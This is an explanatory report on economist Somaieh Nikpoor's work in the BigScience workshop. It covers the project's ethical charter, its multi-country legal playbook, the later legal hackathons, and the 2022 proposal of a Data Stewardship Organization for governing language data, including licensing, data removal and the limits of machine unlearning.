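# Somaieh Nikpoor on data governance and ethics for large language models

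## Who Somaieh Nikpoor is and what she did in BigScience

BigScience was an open research workshop that built a multilingual language model, BLOOM, in 2021 and 2022. Somaieh Nikpoor, an economist who has worked on artificial intelligence policy in the Canadian federal government, was one of four co-chairs of its Legal and Ethical Scholarship group. She also co-wrote a 2022 BigScience paper with 20 other people on data governance, meaning the rules, roles and agreements that determine who may hold, use, share and remove data. She did nearly all of this work with others, and the public documents seldom show who did which part.

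A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict language, and developers can use it for many tasks. During training, the program predicts words, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. Developers usually train a model first on the largest and most varied body of text they can find, then on a narrower task such as translation.

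The first stage requires an enormous amount of text. Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* that the early model BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, while the later Chinchilla learned from more than 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text comes from news and academic articles, blogs, social media posts, radio shows and digitised books. Somebody wrote or spoke all of it and may hold rights in it, and much of it is about other people, who never had a say in its publication. Careless handling by a developer is more likely to hurt someone when the text describes a person or contains their ideas than when it is, for example, a weather report.

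Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, started BigScience in January 2021 with two French public computing bodies, IDRIS and GENCI. The computing power came from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,000 people from 60 countries took part, in 30 working groups.

Five Hugging Face employees wrote that essay, so its explanation of why the project needed ethical and legal work is the organisers' own. They argue that because the cost of training kept rising, large private laboratories did most of the development and seldom shared the details. In their view, this excluded the people whom the systems would affect and left regulators to respond after the harm was done. BigScience was meant to involve such people earlier, while the choice of data or the terms of release could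 still change.

There was also a more practical reason. The workshop wanted text in many languages, from rights-holders in many countries, and it wanted to share the results, but these aims were in tension. At the start, BigScience had not settled how open the dataset would be. In the document describing its working groups to volunteers, it said the dataset would be "possibly full-open-access", or else would sit behind a login portal to comply with privacy law, including the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The organisers were considering the same two options for the model, and engineers could not choose between them on technical grounds.

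The organisers divided this kind of work into ethics, law and governance. Ethics, as Jernite, Ilić and colleagues use the term, guides people's choices, and they adopt it voluntarily. Law binds everyone subject to it and carries sanctions. Governance is how people organise to put both into practice, for instance by deciding who controls access to a dataset and on what terms. The workshop's participants applied all three to running the project, to its data and to the finished model. The results included an ethical charter and a legal playbook covering several jurisdictions.

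### Career

Nikpoor came to these questions from economics and data analysis. She received her PhD from the University of Ottawa in 2017 with the dissertation *Three Essays on Modeling Aging Population*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Somaieh Nikpoor*. Her adviser was Marcel Mérette. An early professional biography, Iasa Global's *SOMAIEH NIKPOOR*, mentions her undergraduate background in mathematical economics and her growing interest in programming.

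Tech Week's *Dr. Somaieh Nikpoor*, a speaker biography from a Singapore technology conference, gives the fullest account of her government posts. At Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, she worked in the Advanced Analytics Lab, where she led the development and delivery of analytical products. At Employment and Social Development Canada, she advised on AI and machine learning and, according to Iasa Global, experimented with machine-learning models to see whether they could improve service delivery. By 2024 she was Lead for Data Science and AI Strategy at Transport Canada, where she drew up plans for adopting AI and analytics based on an organisation's readiness.

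She probably already held that post during BigScience. CAIDP's *RESEARCH GROUP 2021* (2021) describes her as a lead for AI strategy in the federal government without naming the department, but its account of her duties matches the Transport Canada one almost word for word. She is also an adjunct professor in the Technology Innovation Management programme at Carleton University's Sprott School of Business, and Carleton University's *Somaieh Nikpoor* lists both posts.

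Her present position is less certain. Lobbied Canada's *Somaieh Nikpoor*, a page on an unofficial site that republishes lobbying records, lists her as an economic analyst at the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Without an official record, this remains unconfirmed. The page shows one contact each from a health-care association, a music-industry association and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. All three had registered AI as a lobbying subject, which would fit her background, but registrations cover everything an organisation lobbies about, so they don't show what each raised with her.

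None of this work was in law, and her biographies mention no law degree. She could still join BigScience because it was open to researchers and to people with professional expertise relevant to "the social aspects of the project". As a civil servant who had tested machine-learning models and planned their adoption, she fits that description well.

Nikpoor's affiliation on the 2022 paper is the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an independent non-profit that assesses national AI policies and trains people to work on them. She belonged to its research group in the autumn of 2021, and CAIDP's *RESEARCH GROUP 2022 (spring)* (2022) lists her among the team leaders. She was also a federal employee at the time, but she signed the paper as a CAIDP researcher. The paper does not represent a Canadian government position, and nothing in it suggests that CAIDP as an organisation adopted the proposal.

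### Her roles in the workshop

The Legal and Ethical Scholarship group belonged to the part of BigScience that created the dataset. Its one-sentence remit was to discuss legal topics related to data governance and report its findings to the larger data governance group. Nikpoor chaired it with Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, David Lansky and Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face. About sixty people signed up as members, and the group's introductory document was titled "Diagnostics of Legal Landscape for BigScience".

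A chair's job was mostly coordination. BigScience expected chairs to organise how their group reached decisions while leaving members free to raise ideas. They wrote regular summaries for the rest of the workshop, attended meetings of all the chairs and kept the introductory material current for new members. They were also responsible for keeping discussion respectful and seeing that people followed the code of conduct. If nobody else in a group was active, the chairs had to produce a minimal version of its task themselves so that the project would not stall. The legal group may never have needed this, since its list had sixty names, but nothing on record shows how many of those people took part.

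Volunteers joined a group by typing their names into a shared document. Prospective chairs put themselves forward in the same way, but existing chairs had a say, the workshop's organising group voted where there was something to decide, and the organisers (Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face in particular) could ask a chair to step down for doing too little. The organisers apologised in advance for "a certain degree of arbitrariness". Because of these checks, Nikpoor's chairmanship is better evidence of real involvement than her memberships are. The document doesn't show how long she was a chair, since it is undated and includes a warning that the chairs were changing. For some groups, the list of chairs at the front differs from the later entry, but both give the same four names for hers.

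She was also a member of two other groups. The Privacy group studied the protection of personal information in datasets and models, and it planned to remove personally identifying details from the text on which BigScience would train its final model. Nikpoor is the only one of the four legal co-chairs on its list. All four joined the other group, on sharing and accessibility, which was to prepare policies and an ethical framework for releasing the model. The legal group's own remit covered only data, so joining this group gave the co-chairs a place in the discussion of how BLOOM would be released. Their membership does not show what any of them contributed there.

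The 2022 paper presents the data governance group's findings, and Nikpoor is sixteenth of its 21 authors. She is not on that group's membership list, so she probably contributed through the legal group, which existed to provide input to the governance group. Ten of the 21 authors are listed as members of the legal group, and Nikpoor is the only one of its four chairs who signed the paper. She is also one of several hundred people credited on the paper that introduced BLOOM, but with so many names, that credit is very little evidence of how much she contributed.

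It is fair to say that she helped run the group where BigScience did much of its legal thinking, and that she put her name to a proposal that grew partly out of that group. Attributing a particular clause or idea to her would take other evidence, such as drafts or meeting notes with names attached. Her biographies from CAIDP, Carleton and Tech Week do not mention BigScience.

### Statements of her own

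Few statements by Nikpoor alone are on record. According to the CAIDP biographies, she has produced original material with non-profits and start-ups to help people navigate AI ethics, but the biographies include no titles.

Nikpoor gave a talk called "Harnessing AI for Public Good" on the main stage of Tech Week in Singapore on 10 October 2024, about the ethics and governance of AI in the Canadian government. According to the organisers' outline (Tech Week, 2024), the talk was to start with AI in the Canadian public sector and the risks of adopting it. It was then to cover Transport Canada's strategy, including successful applications and difficulties, followed by the federal government's ethical guidelines and case studies of ethical concerns. It was to end by urging business leaders to make responsible adoption a priority.

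The outline shows that data governance was still one of her subjects two years after the BigScience paper, now as one part of the Canadian government's framework for AI, alongside model governance, explainability (making a system's outputs understandable to people) and risk management. It doesn't mention BigScience or language models. Because it lists only topics and not her arguments, one can't tell which applications she thought successful or whether she found the federal guidelines adequate.

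## The ethical charter and the legal playbook

Nikpoor's most specific credit for any BigScience document is for the ethical charter. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte multilingual text corpus on which BigScience trained BLOOM, and lists what each of the paper's more than 50 authors did. According to that list, Nikpoor "co-led the development of ethical/legal charter" and worked on the paper's ethics section. No other author's entry mentions the charter.

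The wording is slightly off, but the credit probably refers to the ethical charter, the only BigScience charter on record. It doesn't make Nikpoor the charter's author. BigScience published the text without authors' names, and according to Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*, Pistilli, one of Nikpoor's co-chairs, coordinated the drafting. Both credits can be true, since a large group discussed the document for months. The evidence linking Nikpoor to the legal playbook is thinner. Law students drafted it, and no source names her as an author. Her known connection is that she co-chaired the group that collected the questions the students answered.

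### The ethical charter

BigScience wrote the charter for three purposes. Contributors needed a statement of core values they could commit to, individually and together. The working groups needed a common reference when drafting documents on particular issues, such as the model's licence. The organisers also hoped to spread these values among other researchers through publications and popular writing.

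Participants began by brainstorming in a shared document, then met every two weeks for months and continued the discussion in writing between meetings. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, report that discussions became emotional when people had to define values they cared about, and that getting many of them involved took considerable effort. Participants engaged more once they had a first draft to argue over. To adopt the latest version, the organisers sent round a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the discussions but left less room for nuance. The researchers don't report how many people answered, so it is unclear what share of the workshop's more than a thousand participants actively endorsed the text. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision.

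The charter has five intrinsic values, which BigScience treated as ends in themselves, and four extrinsic ones, which are means to those ends.

| Intrinsic value | What BigScience meant by it | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Contributors from many countries, languages, fields and kinds of institution | Multilingualism |
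| Reproducibility | Other researchers can repeat the experiments and check the conclusions | Transparency |
| Openness | AI researchers anywhere can join, and the results are open, with regard to the risks | Accessibility |
| Responsibility | Contributors answer for the social and environmental effects of their work | None |

The distinction was meant to make revision easier, since BigScience could replace a means without giving up the end. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger Together*, defend it with the example of transparency. A company might openly announce that its AI system collects all its users' personal data. The system would be transparent, but that wouldn't make it good, so transparency is worth having only for the sake of some further value. The argument is sound, though it could also apply to reproducibility, which BigScience put among the ends. Scientists usually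 want reproducible results because they want reliable ones.

Responsibility is the only end without a matching means, but BigScience supported it with some practical work, including tools to monitor and reduce its models' carbon footprint. This work also includes the legal playbook, which is meant to help researchers respect privacy and intellectual property.

### Harmony and consensus

In the second essay of the organisers' series, Jernite and colleagues explain why they looked outside Western moral theory for a foundation. Utilitarianism judges an act by how much well-being it produces, deontology by whether it respects certain duties, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. In their view, all three work toward a unified definition of values, whereas BigScience wanted an approach that was "agnostic on value definitions". They chose the Confucian idea of harmony, relying on a 2006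 article by the philosopher Chenyang Li. Li's idea of harmony requires more than one party and always depends on context. For BigScience, this meant that people with conflicting views should confront one another until they found a balance, without having to adopt the same view.

This is a better argument for harmony than against the Western theories. W. D. Ross, a deontologist, held that people have several basic duties with no fixed ranking among them. The charter's definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic value come from Chris Heathwood's chapter on value pluralism, which is also Western philosophy. Pistilli and colleagues later drew on John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas too. Harmony gave an international project a reason to expect and tolerate lasting disagreement, but it isn't a procedure for settling disputes.

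The organisers made decisions by consensus, which they distinguished from unanimity. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with all the major objections, so someone could go along with a decision while still preferring another. Decisions that involved several working groups, such as the project's timeline, sometimes required a mixture of video calls, Slack messages and comment threads. In a few cases participants gave up on reaching consensus and asked a core organiser to decide.

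The organisers reconcile the charter's five fixed values with its welcome of plural values by letting people define and rank the five differently. Akiki and colleagues accept that the order may vary, provided that nobody treats any of the values as less important. Working groups could adapt the values to their own subjects, and a member who did not feel aligned with a value had the right to object "at appropriate times and places". BigScience also committed to revising the charter when needed, because it regarded ethics as an ongoing process.

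That answer is reasonable when people disagree about what the values mean or how much to emphasize each one. Someone who worries about misuse of an open model and someone who dislikes restrictions on research can each endorse both openness and responsibility. BigScience addressed this conflict by releasing BLOOM openly under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids listed uses. The answer is less convincing for a member who rejected one of the five intrinsic values outright. BigScience named nobody to hear such an objection and set no procedure for deciding it. Akiki and colleagues also describe the intrinsic values as "unshakable", which is hard to reconcile with the promise of revision.

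Outside researchers had even less say. Laurençon and colleagues released a large part of ROOTS only to people who committed to the charter, so these researchers had to accept values they had not helped choose. Access conditions are common for sensitive datasets, but accepting the charter to get the data is no longer consensus.

### When a member breaks the charter

BigScience held its members accountable both as individuals and as a group, but its charter contains no sanctions. Pistilli and colleagues compare this with a company, where a breach of the ethical code can lead to internal discipline. BigScience was an informal collaboration of volunteers. It had no employees and never became a legal entity. It had a separate code of conduct, and its organisers could ask a chair to step down, but neither was a procedure for enforcing the charter.

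The charter refers readers to the licence and the model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and limitations. BigScience explained that it could not predict everything people would do with its work. The licence therefore addresses misuse by people who receive the model. It offers no remedy against a contributor who, for example, ignores the commitment to reproducibility while building the model.

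Pistilli and colleagues concede that a charter is soft law, which is hard to enforce on its own. They propose that the charter cover how people ought to use a technology, the licence how they must use it, and the technical documentation how they can. In their example, the charter states reproducibility as a value, the licence lets users reuse and study the model, and the model card lists the hardware they would need to repeat the training. If that hardware is out of reach for most researchers, the model card makes the problem visible, and the project can reconsider what it meant by reproducibility.

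Pistilli and colleagues also argue that writing a charter is worthwhile as a moral exercise, because collaborators have to express and negotiate their beliefs before the work begins. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who took part in BigScience. Only 24 of them answered the survey at the end of the project, and its published results don't isolate the charter's effect. Pistilli and colleagues call for research into whether their framework works in practice.

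### The legal playbook

The organisers studied the law of many countries so that participants would know what they could do without risking sanctions. They also regarded regulation as evidence of what different societies value, and wanted to see how each country had turned values like those in the charter into rules.

The legal group had spent months collecting questions from all the working groups before BigScience found people to answer them. New York University's law school assembles teams of students from its LLM (Master of Laws) programme to do unpaid research for public interest organisations. It selected BigScience, in collaboration with the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a non-profit research institute. In the first week of January 2022, more than 30 students took part in what the organisers called a legal hackathon. BigScience noted at the time that most NYU students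 in such teams are already qualified lawyers in their home countries. This made it possible to cover so many legal systems in a week. The students drafted hundreds of pages, which then went through review. The playbook is dated March 2022.

The questions fell under five themes:

- **Intellectual property:** what content the law protects, and whether rights in a text carry over to datasets and models made from it.
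- **Licensing:** what kinds of licence are available for AI systems, and how they interact with terms of use and regulation.
- **Research exceptions:** whether researchers can use protected material more easily than others, and whether other countries have anything like American fair use.
- **Privacy:** what researchers owe to the people described in web content.
- **Regulated content:** whether the law forbids anyone to collect, store or train on certain material.

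The sources disagree about how many countries the students covered. The OECD's *Legal Playbook for Natural Language Processing Researchers (BigScience)*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, lists ten: France, Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil, Colombia, Canada, China, South Korea, Japan and South Africa. Jernite and colleagues count nine jurisdictions. They name the six outside Europe and North America, so their count has room for only three of France, Belgium, Switzerland and Canada. No source explains the difference. The United States is not on the OECD's list, and *BLOOM* (2022) likewise describes the project's legal research as covering jurisdictions outside the United States.

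The playbook was meant for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, and especially for researchers who could not afford legal advice. Each country's chapter has an overview of the legal system followed by answers to common questions. BigScience published the playbook under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it if they give credit.

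### Copying text for research in Canada and Japan

A researcher who copies several million copyrighted articles so that a program can analyse their language is doing text and data mining. Whether this is legal depends heavily on the country.

In Canada, the researcher would probably have to rely on fair dealing, a defence that covers copying for certain purposes, including research, if the copying is fair. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada set out factors for judging fairness, including the purpose of the use, the amount copied and whether the result competes with the original. Copying whole articles counts against fairness, but few people would read a training corpus instead of a newspaper.

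The University of New Brunswick Libraries' *Frequently Asked Questions* concludes that Canadian courts have given researchers too little direction to rely confidently on fair dealing when copying entire works on a large scale. It advises them to ask the copyright owners for permission, which is manageable for one publisher's archive but nearly impossible for a corpus taken from thousands of websites. The guidance is undated, so anyone using it in 2026 would need to check whether Parliament or a court has acted since.

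Japan has a much clearer rule. It amended its Copyright Act in 2018, and Article 30-4 now allows people to use a work without permission if they do not intend to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. The article specifically mentions data analysis. A researcher may therefore copy novels to study patterns in their language, but not to give them to colleagues to read. The exception also does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, explain that the amendment was meant to promote innovation where the use has no significant effect on the market for the work. They consider the defence narrower than American fair use.

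A Japanese government advisory body also published guidelines in March 2024. They are not binding, but Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes them as an important practical reference. They address which country's law applies, a question any international project would face. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* reports that the advisory body left this to the courts to decide case by case, but thought Japanese law more likely to apply if the program collecting the data runs on a server in Japan. A researcher in Canada who copies Japanese text onto a server in France therefore cannot assume that Article 30-4 offers any protection.

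Besides copyright, contracts can also be an obstacle. *‘Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?’* (2021) notes that the terms of service of platforms such as Twitter can restrict copying once a user has accepted them. The white paper *Legal Literacies for Text Data Mining—Cross-Border* finds that licence agreements often dominate the analysis when research crosses borders, and that the overall risk may remain hard to quantify.

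The students could have described Article 30-4 in March 2022, but not the guidelines that followed two years later. Other chapters went out of date sooner. A 2019 European Union directive required member states to introduce exceptions for text and data mining, and Belgium passed its law to do so in June 2022, three months after the date on the playbook. Predictions about future law are even riskier. In 2023 Pistilli and colleagues expected Canada's Bill C-27 to bring in new rules for AI, but the bill lapsed in 2025 without becoming law.

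BigScience anticipated this and told readers that the playbook was not legal advice and described the law only at or around its "Last Updated" date. A researcher can still use such a guide to find the relevant statute and work out what to ask a lawyer, but not to learn whether the statute has changed or how a court would treat a particular dataset. Keeping ten chapters current would take regular work by lawyers in each country, and BigScience had no way to pay contributors. By contrast, practising law firms write the guides published by Chambers, a legal publisher, which updated the Japanese chapter of *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* on 2 September 2026.

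### The later hackathons

The organisers held new hackathons on new questions rather than revising the playbook each year. The students' work shifted from what researchers may do toward what people can do when AI affects them.

AI2 hosted the second hackathon in March 2023, with about 50 hours of research per student. BigScience and AI2's *BigScience & AI2 Legal Hackathon* (2023) set two subjects: standard wording for the restrictions in responsible AI licences, and legal ways for artists, writers and social media users to assert rights over training data. One of the resulting memos examines whether licensors could enforce such restrictions through contract or copyright law, including across borders. In 2024 students wrote about deepfakes and election influence, the privacy problems of data scraping, and the differences between European and American regulation.

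*AI Legal Hackathons*, a website by AI2, Hugging Face and NYU, collects some of this work. It credits the 2023 and 2024 memos to named students, and Nikpoor's name is not on any of them. It credits the playbook only to the BigScience Workshop, without naming the people who wrote its chapters.

The partner for 2026 was Data & Society, a non-profit that studies the social effects of technology. The brief, Data & Society and BigScience (2025), is dated March 2025 in its heading, but the file dates from February 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because the brief links to a nurses' union statement about the executive order against state AI regulation that President Trump signed in December 2025. The organisers proposed three projects. The first would map the laws that American communities can use to challenge data centres, which strain local water and electricity supplies, or to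 influence how companies build them. The second would look for legal grounds on which workers could contest unsuitable AI tools in their workplaces. The third would compare the industrial strategies of the United States and China, including each government's stated goals and its tactics for pursuing them.

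## The 2022 proposal for governing language data

The charter and the playbook could help BigScience's researchers choose text responsibly, but somebody also had to store the text, control access to it and respond when people wanted their words removed. In a 2022 paper, Jernite and colleagues, including Nikpoor, proposed dividing this work among institutions around the world. A new body, the Data Stewardship Organization (DSO), would coordinate them. The paper describes a design, with BigScience as its case study, but does not report a measured trial. According to *BLOOM*, BigScience had not fully established the DSO when it trained its model.

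Text from many countries falls under many legal systems, and the people in it have little say over how it is used or what counts as good text. Jernite and colleagues point out that NLP researchers often call writing in a prestigious variety of a language "clean" and social media posts "noisy". Developers who filter out "noisy" text may therefore exclude the way that less powerful groups write.

The proposal concerns access to data and control over it. Jernite and colleagues separate this work from choosing sources and writing software, though all three depend on one another. To protect phone numbers in a dataset, for example, somebody has to decide what local law requires, programmers have to write software that finds the numbers, and the people choosing sources may avoid ones with many phone numbers.

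### Why existing arrangements were not enough

Central archives such as the Linguistic Data Consortium keep their datasets unchanged, so researchers who download the same dataset can compare their results fairly. But each archive alone decides how to share its data, and the people represented in the data generally can't see or challenge those decisions.

Public repositories let users upload datasets. Hugging Face runs a popular one, and three of the paper's authors worked there. Uploaders must work out whether they have a legal right to share the data, often without the money or expertise to do so. Jernite and colleagues consider contestation, the right to object to the inclusion of one's data and have it removed, "difficult if not practically impossible" under this system.

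Open-data projects try to make up for corporate secrecy. The developers of the T5 model did not release its training data for almost two years, until AI2 recreated the dataset and published it for others to study. But openness also makes it very difficult to remove personal details, because downloaded copies may circulate for years after the publisher deletes those details from the original.

The closest model that Jernite and colleagues found was Wikimedia, the group of projects that includes Wikipedia. Contributors supply knowledge, editors look after it, the Wikimedia Foundation supports them, and researchers and companies reuse the results. Editors write and continually revise their own policies, and volunteers build many of the tools. The DSO divides roles in a similar way, and its members share tools and can change its rules.

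The proposal also tries to avoid a weakness of Wikimedia, whose content licences limit contributors' control over how others use their work. Some Indigenous communities fear exploitation if they share knowledge on those terms. The DSO would let communities use their own licences.

### Eight values and where they came from

Jernite and colleagues based the structure on eight values, separate from those in the charter.

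| Value | Meaning in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination | Equal access to cultural resources and use of language technology without prejudice |
| Autonomy, consent and contestation | Meaningful control by individuals and communities over whether public resources include their language data |
| Privacy | Control over who may have access to information that identifies you |
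| Just rewards | A share in the financial and social benefits from the use of your language and data |
| Licensing and attribution | Legal control over your data and the product of your work |
| Local knowledge | Priority for local values and circumstances in local decisions |
| Participation | Revision of the values as the people involved give feedback and their needs change |
| Beneficence | A general "do no harm" limit on all the other values |

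The data governance group's three co-leads wrote most of its planning documents, and other participants commented on them. One co-lead then put the documents in chronological order, highlighted the values that people had named and noted others that their comments implied. About ten people discussed these notes and wrote definitions together during meetings before agreeing on names for the values. They wanted a basic set of values within two months, before many more people joined. The group later grew past fifty, and newcomers learned the values when they joined.

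An early web page, BigScience's *Data Governance*, lists only five values, leaving out local knowledge, participation and just rewards. The demand for a fair share of the benefits came especially from participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, who warned that fully open data could lead to exploitation. The final list reflects their concern, so the discussion added to what the co-leads had first written.

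Jernite and colleagues nevertheless warn that participants write values that favour themselves, because the first people to set a standard tend to protect their own interests, even where others need protection more urgently. BigScience's membership was international but represented only a small portion of the world's cultures and social settings.

To reduce this bias, they compared their list with international human rights texts. They found support for non-discrimination in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for privacy in the covenant on civil and political rights, and for just rewards in the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. They considered these texts insufficient too, so they added local knowledge and participation. Scholars dispute how universal the texts' underlying idea of a human being is, and human rights debates have mostly concerned individuals and states,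 whereas language data also passes between communities and companies.

They seem to recognise that the remedy is only partial. A community has to join the structure before it can help revise the values, and the proposal has no procedure for settling disagreements between members about what to revise.

### Six roles and one newspaper archive

Suppose a French newspaper wants to make its archive available for language research. The proposal has six roles, and one person or institution can hold several.

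| Role | Task | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holder | Decides whether to share data in which it has privacy, property or other rights | A freelance journalist, or a woman quoted in an article |
| Data provider | Brings data into the structure | The newspaper |
| Data host | Stores the data and controls access | A French library |
| Data modeler | Uses the data to train or study models | A university laboratory in Brazil |
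| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings everyone together and maintains standard licences and shared tools | A body with representatives of all the other roles |
| Data helper | Gives legal advice or speaks for people whom the technology affects | Lawyers and advocacy groups |

The newspaper first checks its rights. It can set conditions for articles it owns, but for a freelancer's work it can grant only what the freelancer has allowed. It decides to permit non-commercial research and signs a licence with the library.

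The library can decline part of the archive. It prepares the rest, for instance by removing phone numbers, and the licence may require it to give the newspaper the cleaned version in return. The library also adds its own condition that nobody may use the archive to build profiles of private individuals.

Under the flow-down rule, each party passes on the restrictions it received along with its own. To get access, the laboratory must therefore accept the newspaper's condition, the library's condition and a ban on sharing copies. It may also have to replace its copy with the library's latest version at fixed intervals. Jernite and colleagues don't specify an interval, so this example uses six months.

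A woman whom the newspaper quoted about her debts in 2009 now wants the passage removed, but she first has to find out that the library holds it. An early draft of the values would have given people "relatively easy access to know that they are in the data", but the final definition of contestation leaves this out.

She sends her request to the library, which decides whether it is legitimate under local law and norms. Jernite and colleagues want hosts to be close to providers and rights-holders partly because a library and a complainant in the same country can rely on the same law. If the library agrees, it deletes the passage from its own copy. The laboratory loses the passage at its next update, up to six months later.

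This works only because the laboratory may not pass on copies and must update its own. If it could give the archive to colleagues, the library would not know whom to contact, and those colleagues would have no duty to update their copies. If the laboratory never had to update its copy, the passage would remain on its computers even if nobody had shared it.

BigScience considered a stricter rule. Its briefing for institutions that might join, *Data Governance Information for Data Custodians*, rules out direct downloads within the structure. If the laboratory could work only on the library's computers, deleting the data once would be enough. But Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue that developers could not feasibly train models this way. They conclude that whoever controls the data can only punish leaks after discovering them, perhaps with the help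 of hidden marks that identify the source.

The briefing also leaves newspapers and libraries free to do what they like with their data outside the structure. The article could stay on the newspaper's website, where a company that never joined could copy it. The woman would have to take that up with the newspaper and the company.

### Reproducible research against removal

If another laboratory repeats the experiment a year later, it will receive a slightly different archive. Reproducibility was one of the charter's five ends, but it isn't among the eight values here. Jernite and colleagues accept that researchers need some ability to repeat experiments, but say this need must be understood in the context of contestation rights, so in practice removing data takes priority over reproducibility.

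Jernite and colleagues give a fuller answer in the third essay in the organisers' series, arguing that research can be reproducible without open data. Hosts can publish standard descriptions and visualisations of a dataset and let other researchers see the text for a specific purpose. Using only text that anyone may redistribute would exclude communities that want to take part without giving up control.

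This answer works well for many experiments, since removing a few paragraphs from billions of words will hardly change a model's average score on a translation test. It works less well for a study of whether a model memorised a particular passage, because nobody can repeat that study without the passage. Withdrawing an entire newspaper archive could also affect average results. Hosts could at least record how much they removed and when, so that later researchers know why their results differ.

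### One licence or many

A standard licence helps a small radio station that can't afford a lawyer, but it may not suit a community whose idea of ownership differs from that of the lawyers who wrote it. Jernite and colleagues cite a Māori data sovereignty licence as one local alternative. They propose that the DSO offer a template, printed in the paper's appendix, and let providers use their own terms instead if they prefer.

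Difficulties arise when a host combines data from providers with different licence terms. One may forbid commercial use while another requires that any research benefit speakers of its language. The DSO would maintain a classification of licences, with rules for combining their restrictions, and update it when a new licence didn't fit. That should work for common conditions such as non-commercial use, but someone would still have to judge each project against a condition like "benefit speakers". Research on the problem continues, and *Terms of Care* (2026) examines how communities can turn shared norms into licence terms that they can enforce.

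Negotiating with each provider also limits how much text can be collected. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a publicly funded European collection of text from web archives, whose creators collect the text first and accept requests to take it down. They defend this approach by arguing that most smaller languages have no other source of comparable size. This is a serious objection to the DSO, because requiring agreement in advance could leave the least represented languages with the least data. But a take-down channel helps only people who know their text is in the collection.

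### Who pays and who is responsible

Jernite and colleagues don't explain how the DSO would support itself. In early slides, BigScience's governance group had left open whether the DSO should be a trust, another kind of non-profit or a company. The group's key questions also included who would make decisions, who would be liable and what the DSO would own. At that stage the DSO was to approve ethical standards and decide whether to take on a dataset. In the published design it mostly helps others reach agreements and isn't a party to any of them.

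If the library ignored the woman's request, she would therefore have no contract with the DSO to rely on, only whatever rights the law gave her against the library. In a data trust, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, people entrust their rights to a trustee who is legally bound to act in their interest. They can then hold the trustee responsible, although *Terms of Care* reports concerns that trusts may reinforce existing inequalities of power.

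Chan and colleagues call their plan for a national data trust "complementary" to the 2022 proposal. The trust would collect text from the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. This money could fund the trust and support artists and others whose work the developers use. They argue that one person who withholds their data has almost no bargaining power, since a few documents make no significant difference to a model. A trust that controlled most of the data could demand better terms. But it would gain this power partly by collecting text without asking each author first, so it relies less on individual consent than the DSO does.

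Akiki and colleagues report that the BigScience workshop had no funds for licensing fees, and that Hugging Face often contributed resources when deadlines approached. They doubt the project would have achieved as much without this help. A permanent organisation would need steadier support. BigScience initially asked hosts to serve data for at least one year, but people may ask for removal decades after an article appears.

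Just rewards are also hard to provide without income, and the template licence charges no fees. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) proposes spending licensing revenue on expanding datasets for languages that have little data. Its creators built an isiXhosa speech dataset and found that training on it improved speech recognition by up to 4.6%. This result is evidence that the data is useful, but it doesn't show that licences would bring in enough money to maintain it.

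### How much say people would gain

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, doubt that communities can meaningfully shape a model intended for almost every use, a limit they call the "participatory ceiling". Companies have little incentive to share control, and people can judge a particular tool in their own workplace more easily than an abstract system with many uses. Suresh and colleagues reviewed methods such as public votes on a model's rules, but did not test anything like the DSO.

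Their argument still applies to part of the proposal. The woman can ask for her passage back and the newspaper can restrict how others use its archive, but neither can decide whether the laboratory should build its model. Suresh and colleagues recommend organising people around a field such as health care or journalism. For example, a journalists' union could negotiate one licence for many newsrooms. The DSO could include such a union as a provider or an advocate, and the union would have more influence than a single newspaper.

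Agreeing to AI training also doesn't settle who controls the model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes a dataset that 15 British choirs agreed to create for training AI. The choirs had a data steward and a governance framework, yet they don't decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for.

### After a model has been trained

Deleting the woman's words from the library's archive doesn't change a model already trained on them. Jernite and colleagues recognise that people may be able to extract personal information from a trained model, and say that hosts must consider how to reduce the risk of memorisation when they share data. They don't offer a way to remove a passage from a finished model. A provider or host can end the template agreement, but that doesn't affect models developers have already completed.

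Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define removal strictly. After removal, the model should be statistically indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one trained from scratch on the whole training set without the passage. They note that exact removal is rarely attainable for large models.

Many "unlearning" methods only stop a model from repeating the material. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which people recovered supposedly removed information by rephrasing a question, asking in another language or training the model a little more. Even if the laboratory's model no longer answered questions about the woman's debts, it could still contain the information. A practitioner quoted in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) wanted "provable unlearning processes" for this reason.

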